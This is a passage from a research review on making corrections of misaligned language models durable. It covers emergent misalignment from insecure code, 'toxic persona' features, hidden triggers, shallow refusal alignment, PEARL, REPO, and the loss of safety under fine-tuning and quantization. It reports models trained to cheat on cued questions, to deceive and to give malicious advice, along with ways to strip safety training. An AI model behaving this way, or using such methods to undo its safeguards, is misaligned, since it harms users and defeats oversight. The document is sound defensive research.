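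All of these datasets made the model broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also misaligned OpenAI's o3-mini, although the model received only a score for each answer and had no harmful text to imitate.

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct examples. After 35 steps with four examples each, fine-tuning on secure code had reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, so the health data also corrected kinds of harm that it did not cover.

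On a broader set of tests, some misaligned behaviours were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model corrected with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Training on another subject seems to have removed the broad misalignment more thoroughly than the habit of writing insecure code, which had caused it.

A hidden trigger may also bring back the broad misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied mitigations that included later training on helpful, honest and harmless conversations. The models could pass standard tests but behave as badly as uncorrected ones when the prompt contained certain cues, some of which were hard to predict. A low rate of misalignment on 44 prompts is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to new triggers.

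### Persona features

Wang and colleagues explain both the misalignment and its reversal through personas, or characters with consistent traits, that the model learned during pretraining. They looked for these with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction in the activations. Their search had four steps:

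1. Measure how much each of 2.1 million features became more active on the 44 prompts after harmful fine-tuning.
2. Select the 1,000 features with the largest average increase.
3. Add each feature's direction $d$ to the original model's activations, $a' = a + \alpha d$, to see whether this causes misalignment. Subtract it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether they recover.
4. Interpret the ten strongest features by reading the texts in which they are most active.

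The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", was most active in speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Changing a feature and observing the result gives better evidence of a cause than mapping activations. Several of the other features represented sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

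Training on bad answers could strengthen such a persona because the persona makes all those answers more likely at once. The model would then also show the persona's other traits, such as advising people to commit crimes. By the same logic, correct answers on almost any subject could weaken the persona. This would explain why so few examples were needed, and why correct health advice could fix a model trained on insecure code.

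The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the rate of misaligned answers was still zero. Broad misalignment appeared with 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same field, to cancel out the ordinary effects of training on that subject. Of 126 features that looked relevant, 25 caused misalignment when strengthened. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

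Weakening harmful features or strengthening safety-related ones could reduce misalignment to about 1%. In Llama 3.1 8B trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for the assistant's identity reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. But the features that caused the most misalignment were not always the best to suppress, and models trained on bad security advice were harder to correct. This suggests that several personas contribute to misalignment, in proportions that depend on the training data.

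Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most strongly. They found villains, stories of domination and sarcastic commentary. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not cause coherent misalignment, even when the researchers arranged them as answers to prompts. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote new prompts and answers inspired by the documents, fine-tuning Gemma 3 on this data raised its misalignment to 10.4%. Data made the same way from random documents raised it to 4.0%.

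The content therefore mattered, but so did the format or the AI-written phrasing, and this experiment can't separate those two. A training example used for correction may thus activate a harmful feature strongly without causing much harm itself. The search also used a public collection in place of the models' undisclosed pretraining data, so it doesn't show where the personas came from.

### A shared cause or more refusals?

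A correction could work on new harmful prompts by weakening something that many harmful answers have in common, or by making the model refuse more often overall. Both would lower attack success rates, but refusing more often would make the model less useful.

The reversal of emergent misalignment supports a shared cause. Training on secure code gives a model no practice in refusing, yet it stopped the model from giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The effect of steering single features also supports a shared cause. However, the findings on hidden triggers suggest that this cause may still be present but inactive in ordinary contexts.

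The evidence from jailbreaks is more mixed. Circuit breakers reduced the average success rate of attacks on Llama to 3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 4.0% to 5.2%, so more frequent refusal doesn't easily explain the result. Safe Unlearning was about as effective against attacks, but it raised refusals of harmless prompts to 29.6%, so at least part of its effect on Llama may come from general caution. On Mistral, these refusals rose only from 2.8% to 7.2%. Both models also answered at least 97% of 100 harmless questions on subjects related to the harmful ones.

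*Exclusive Unlearning* stopped almost all attacks by disabling the model outside one subject, without identifying anything specific to harm. A low attack success rate is therefore not enough to judge a correction. Circuit breakers gave nonsensical answers to harmful prompts more often than Safe Unlearning did, so a good test has to count refusals, nonsense and useful answers separately.

A better experiment would train two copies of a model on a single kind of harm, such as theft. One copy would learn only to refuse, and the other would learn to suppress harmful answers. The researchers would adjust the strength of training until both copies were equally safe on new questions about theft. They would then test both copies on other kinds of harm, pairing each harmful request with a harmless one in similar words. If the correction mainly increases refusal, the model should refuse more of the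 harmless requests as it becomes safer on the harmful ones. If it weakens a cause specific to harmful behaviour, the model should keep answering the harmless requests.

The researchers should also test both copies with refusal disabled. Forcing a harmful opening disables it only partly, because the model can still refuse partway through an answer. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a few directions in the activations largely control refusal, so removing those directions would be a stronger test. If refusal alone prevented harmful answers, they should return. If they stay rare, the researchers could restore the suspected shared feature by steering. If harmful answers then returned across several subjects, that would be good evidence that the correction had worked by weakening that feature.

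## Whether the correction survives further training

A model that almost never misbehaves right after a correction may need very little further training to start misbehaving again. This matters because developers and users often train a finished model further, and many compress its weights to make it cheaper to run. A few steps of training in the opposite direction undid Tang and Khanna's corrections for deception. Zhang and colleagues report no such test of LANCET.

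In the fullest comparison so far, corrections usually lasted longest when the model had been trained with reinforcement learning to recover from answers that began badly. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also undo safety training, though the damage depends heavily on how the fine-tuning changes the weights. The evidence on whether corrections survive compression is mixed.

### Shallow corrections

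Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. The probability of a harmful response $y$ is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_{>1} \mid x, y_1)$$

Suppose a model starts a harmful answer to half of a set of requests and nearly always finishes the answers it starts. If a correction lowers the starting rate from 50% to 0.1%, harmful answers almost disappear from any ordinary test, even if the finishing rate stays close to 100%. Later training then only has to restore the first token to bring the harmful answers back.

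Llama 2 7B without alignment training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues began its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned to continue a refusal during pretraining, so alignment only had to teach it to start one. The aligned and unaligned models' predictions differed most on the first few tokens of harmful answers and much less afterwards. When the researchers fine-tuned the aligned model on 100 harmful examples, six gradient steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions for the early tokens changed most.

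Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain this through the gradient. SFT raises the logit of a target token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5% and a later word 95%, SFT raises the first word's logit 19 times as much. In real refusals, the later words had probabilities nearer 50%, so the effect is weaker than in their idealised proof. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens get more of the training signal because they also affect every later prediction.

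One remedy is to train the model to recover after it has begun a harmful response. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which the response could start with up to 100 harmful tokens and then turn into a refusal. When the model was forced to begin with ten harmful tokens, this training reduced the rate of harmful answers from 51.5% to 2.9%. The model also lost less of its safety in later harmless fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety training. Lyu and colleagues point out that a response can also turn harmful after a long refusal, so a model needs to be able to recover at any point.

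### PEARL

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a reinforcement-learning method and compares it with other methods on two kinds of misbehaving model.

The first kind of model cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a professor chose it. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to do this with 2,000 examples, four-fifths of which contained cues. The cheating rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the cue but answers with the cued option when the cue is added. To correct these models, they used 1,000 other questions with cues, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer.

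The second kind is a GPT-OSS-20B model that developed emergent misalignment after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. A judge model rated 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended prompts as misaligned. No specific cue triggers this behaviour, so the correction used 500 general safety questions with answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning) builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, response $i$ has the advantage

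$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

GRPO training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one of four responses earns +1 and the others −1, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. If all four earn +1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A partly corrected model rarely produces a bad answer by itself, so it learns little from GRPO and rarely practises recovering from bad answers.

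PEARL supplies the bad beginnings:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training prompt from the uncorrected model and store those that show the bad behaviour.
2. Optionally, warm the model up with one pass of SFT on good answers.
3. For each prompt, set up three starting points. One is the prompt alone. The other two add the opening of a stored bad response, cut off at a random point.
4. Let the current model write four or eight continuations from each starting point, and score only the new text.
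5. Compute advantages separately for each starting point, and update the model on the new tokens only.

For example, a stored response might contain sensible reasoning about a question, followed by a remark that a hint points to option E. The model continues from there and receives +1 for the right answer or −1 for E. PEARL ignores continuations that choose another wrong option. It compares continuations only with others from the same starting point, so that the bare prompt, which is the easy case, doesn't dominate the harder ones.

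### How long the corrections lasted

The table gives the results for the cheating GPT-OSS-20B model. "SFT from bad openings" trains on the same kind of partial bad responses as PEARL, but the model learns to imitate a fixed recovery. PEARL and GRPO ran without the warm-up.

| | Accuracy with cue | Cheating after correction | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
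|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 14.0% | 70.3% | – | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 31.8% | 44.7% | – | – | – |
| SFT | 51.1% | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| SFT from bad openings | 48.5% | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 50.8% | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 55.4% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

SFT, GRPO and PEARL all appeared successful at first, and their results were still fairly similar after the models were trained on 500 cheating examples. After 2,000, PEARL's model followed cues slightly less often than the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had followed them on 26.1% of questions before it was trained to cheat. The SFT and GRPO models followed them more often than the original. Training on harmless mathematics and code roughly doubled the cheating rate for all three methods tested. PEARL's final rate in that test was low more because it started low than because cheating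 returned more slowly.

On the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, PEARL initially reduced cheating to 1.6%, compared with 3.9% for SFT. After further training on 500 cheating examples, both models cheated about 7.5% of the time, and after 2,000, the SFT model cheated clearly less. He et al. suggest that SFT benefited from data aimed directly at the cue, but the same data was available for GPT-OSS-20B, where SFT did worse. Model size or chance may also have played a part.

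On Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent had the lowest cheating rate, 0.6%, but the model answered only 0.7% of the questions with cues correctly, so a cheating rate needs an accuracy figure beside it. GRPO without the warm-up failed, with 74.8% cheating. Further training on harmless reasoning then cut this to 5.2%, so later training can also repair a failed correction.

For the broadly misaligned model, the main figures for GRPO and PEARL include the warm-up. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after each correction and again after retraining on insecure code. The first row is a GPT-OSS-20B model that had not been trained on insecure code before.

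| | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| SFT from bad openings | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| SFT on secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Every corrected model in the table ended up less misaligned than the one that had not been misaligned before. Tang and Khanna found the opposite for deception, which came back more easily than a model could learn it from scratch. The safety data probably did more than cancel the effects of the insecure code. On 48 other prompts, PEARL again had the lowest misalignment rate after 18,000 examples, 2.0%, compared with 5.9% for GRPO and 10.4% for SFT. Harmless reasoning data did not bring the misalignment back.

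### What makes PEARL last

Sampling and scoring the model's own recoveries, as PEARL does, seems to matter more for durability than showing the model one written recovery. SFT started from the same kind of bad openings as PEARL but rebounded to 12.5%, so the openings alone don't explain PEARL's durability.

Part of PEARL's lead over GRPO comes from differences other than the bad openings, including up to three times as many sampled responses. When He and colleagues dropped the warm-up, GRPO's misalignment after 18,000 insecure-code examples was 3.2% with 8 responses per prompt and 1.5% with 24, as many as PEARL used. PEARL's rate was 0.1%, or one answer in 800. Dropping the warm-up and sampling more therefore closed most of the gap between PEARL and GRPO's headline 6.3%. The bad openings still seem to add something, although the figures come without a spread and so probably describe single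 runs. In the cheating test, GRPO ended at over 20% after 2,000 examples with eight responses, down from 36.3% with four, which suggests that extra sampling helped there too.

PEARL's reward for the misaligned model came from GPT-4o-mini, which also judged the final answers. To check whether this biased the results, He and colleagues had three other models judge the answers, and PEARL's rate of misaligned answers stayed at or below 1.4% throughout the retraining. Any refusal scores 80 out of 100 under the judging rules, so a model that refused everything would have no misaligned answers. PEARL's average score was about 88, so it did not refuse everything, but nobody measured how often it refused harmless requests. The only test of utility was accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which was 55.2% before the training on insecure code and 53.3% after the broad correction.

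The retraining was also fairly gentle. One pass through 2,000 cheating examples took about 16 updates, compared with almost 190 when the model first learned to cheat. The retraining used LoRA, which tends to do less damage than changing all the weights. When the learning rate was five times higher, all the corrections to the cheating model degraded badly and PEARL no longer led.

### Erasing toxicity from the model's representations

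PEARL changes what a model does from a bad starting point. Another approach is to remove the internal features that make toxic text possible. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with REPO, a method that uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one toxic and one not.

A small network, the discriminator, reads the language model's activations at each token and guesses which kind of continuation they came from. The language model trains to make this guess fail:

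$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) - (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{disc}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{disc}}$ is the discriminator's error, which the discriminator is trained to lower and the language model is trained to raise. The KL term, computed on the non-toxic text, keeps the language model from raising this error by scrambling its activations on all text. A model computes its next-token logits directly from its final activations, so if those activations were the same on toxic text as on harmless text, the predictions would be the same too.

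Sepahvand and colleagues then tried to bring the toxicity back by fine-tuning for three epochs, either on ten toxic examples or on a larger set of harmless ones. The scores below estimate how likely a reader is to find the output toxic. Before correction, the scores were 0.513 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.486 for Gemma 2B.

| | GPT-2, corrected | After toxic data | After harmless data | Gemma, corrected | After toxic data | After harmless data |
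|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.245 | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.453 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.314 | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.421 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.362 | 0.356 | 0.579 | 0.344 |

REPO's models were the least toxic after every kind of retraining, and retraining on harmless data had almost no effect on them. On Gemma, toxicity rose least with NPO and circuit breakers, but those methods had removed little of it to begin with. REPO also resisted optimised prompts well. On GPT-2, however, projecting out REPO's change to the activations raised toxicity to 0.308, about the same as for DPO (0.315), so the erasure was incomplete.

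How much REPO erases depends on the discriminator. On a smaller GPT-2 model, toxicity was 0.240 with a one-layer discriminator and 0.191 with a two-layer one. A stronger discriminator might detect more of what remains. Both models in the table are small pretrained models without alignment training, and ten examples is a much weaker test than the thousands He and colleagues used. Toxicity may also be easy to erase because it often lies in particular words. Making the activations indistinguishable might be harder for cheating, where the bad answer differs from the good one by a single letter.

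### Ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can accidentally undo its safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on everyday instructions and measured how many harmful requests the models then answered. They also tested versions that had first received extra training on about 10,000 refusals.

| | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 |
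|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| With extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Extra refusal training brought the initial rate of harmful responses to zero but gave little or no protection against full fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning on 100 examples undid far less of the correction, though this difference shrank with more data. However, the full fine-tuning was harsh enough to lower Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0% after only 100 examples. A careful developer would probably notice that drop and train more gently.

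The lost refusals were easy to recover. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. They also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. The quick recovery is stronger evidence for their conclusion than this result, since the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next token.

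Whoever runs the later fine-tuning can also limit how much it changes the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues multiplied each token's SFT gradient by $2\sigma(-\beta_t h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the token's log-ratio to the aligned model. This weight shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under the aligned model, the reverse of NPO's weight. With $h_t = 2$, the weight is 0.04 for tokens two to five, where $\beta_t = 2$, and 0.90 for later tokens, where $\beta_t = 0.1$. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the weighting, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. The method only works if the person doing the fine-tuning chooses to use it.

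Some apparent relearning is a general effect of further training that would occur without the correction. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning made every corrected model follow misleading cues more often, but the original models changed in the same way. Once that change was subtracted, the relapse in the Gemma models was indistinguishable from zero. He et al. report no such control for their reasoning data, so part of the rise in cheating from 5.9% to 11.1% after SFT may also be a general effect.

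How a model learned a behaviour also affects how long the behaviour lasts. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-32B and found that an extra stage of training before alignment SFT made the aligned behaviour more resistant to later harmless training. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) cites evidence that models forget facts faster when they learned them from identical text than when they learned them from paraphrases. If the same is true of behaviour, a correction trained on varied examples should last longer than one trained on stock sentences.

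### Compressing the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. *QUAIL* (2026) shows how this can cancel a correction. If the weights lie between $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$, rounding to $N$ bits gives

$$Q(w) = w_{\min} + \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w - w_{\min}}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

Compressing weights between −0.1 and 0.1 to 4 bits rounds them to values 0.0125 apart. A correction that moves a weight by 0.001 then has only about an 8% chance of changing its rounded value, so compression usually removes the correction to that weight.

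In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that 4-bit compression, which rounds a model's weights, restored roughly five to seven percentage points of accuracy on hazardous biology questions after gradient-based unlearning. They estimate that unlearning typically changes each weight of Llama 3.1 8B by about a millionth, while the narrowest rounding step is more than 800 times as large, so rounding can erase the change. The methods whose effects survived compression had mostly lowered accuracy very little in the first place, by 1.6 points on average. They therefore restrict the correction to a small part of the network and change each weight there enough to alter its rounded value. With this method, compression lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by a further four points.

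Rounding erases most small changes to the weights, but the few weights that cross a boundary move by a whole step. The average change therefore stays about the same but is concentrated in a few haphazardly selected weights. This may be why compression often restores only part of what a model had forgotten. LANCET's proximity penalty keeps changes to the weights small, which could make its correction more vulnerable to rounding. REPO makes larger changes than DPO or NPO, which might help its correction survive.

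Other results on compression vary widely. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a study in which compression restored up to 83% of unlearned information. *KUDA* (2026), whose method unlearns information by changing a model's internal representations, found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit compression raised a score for remembered content from 19.4 to 28.8 on news but lowered it from 30.9 to 25.5 on books.

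Those experiments removed knowledge, but findings on safety behaviour are also unsettled. According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), some researchers have found that moderate compression makes models harder to jailbreak and heavy compression makes them easier. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), compressing three models to 3 bits produced stereotyped answers on 6% to 21% of the test items where they had previously shown no bias. Checking that a compressed model still works well does not rule this out. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) compared 51 combinations of model and compression, and every link between a quality measure and a safety measure was positive for some models and negative for others. Developers therefore have to repeat the safety tests on a compressed model before releasing it.
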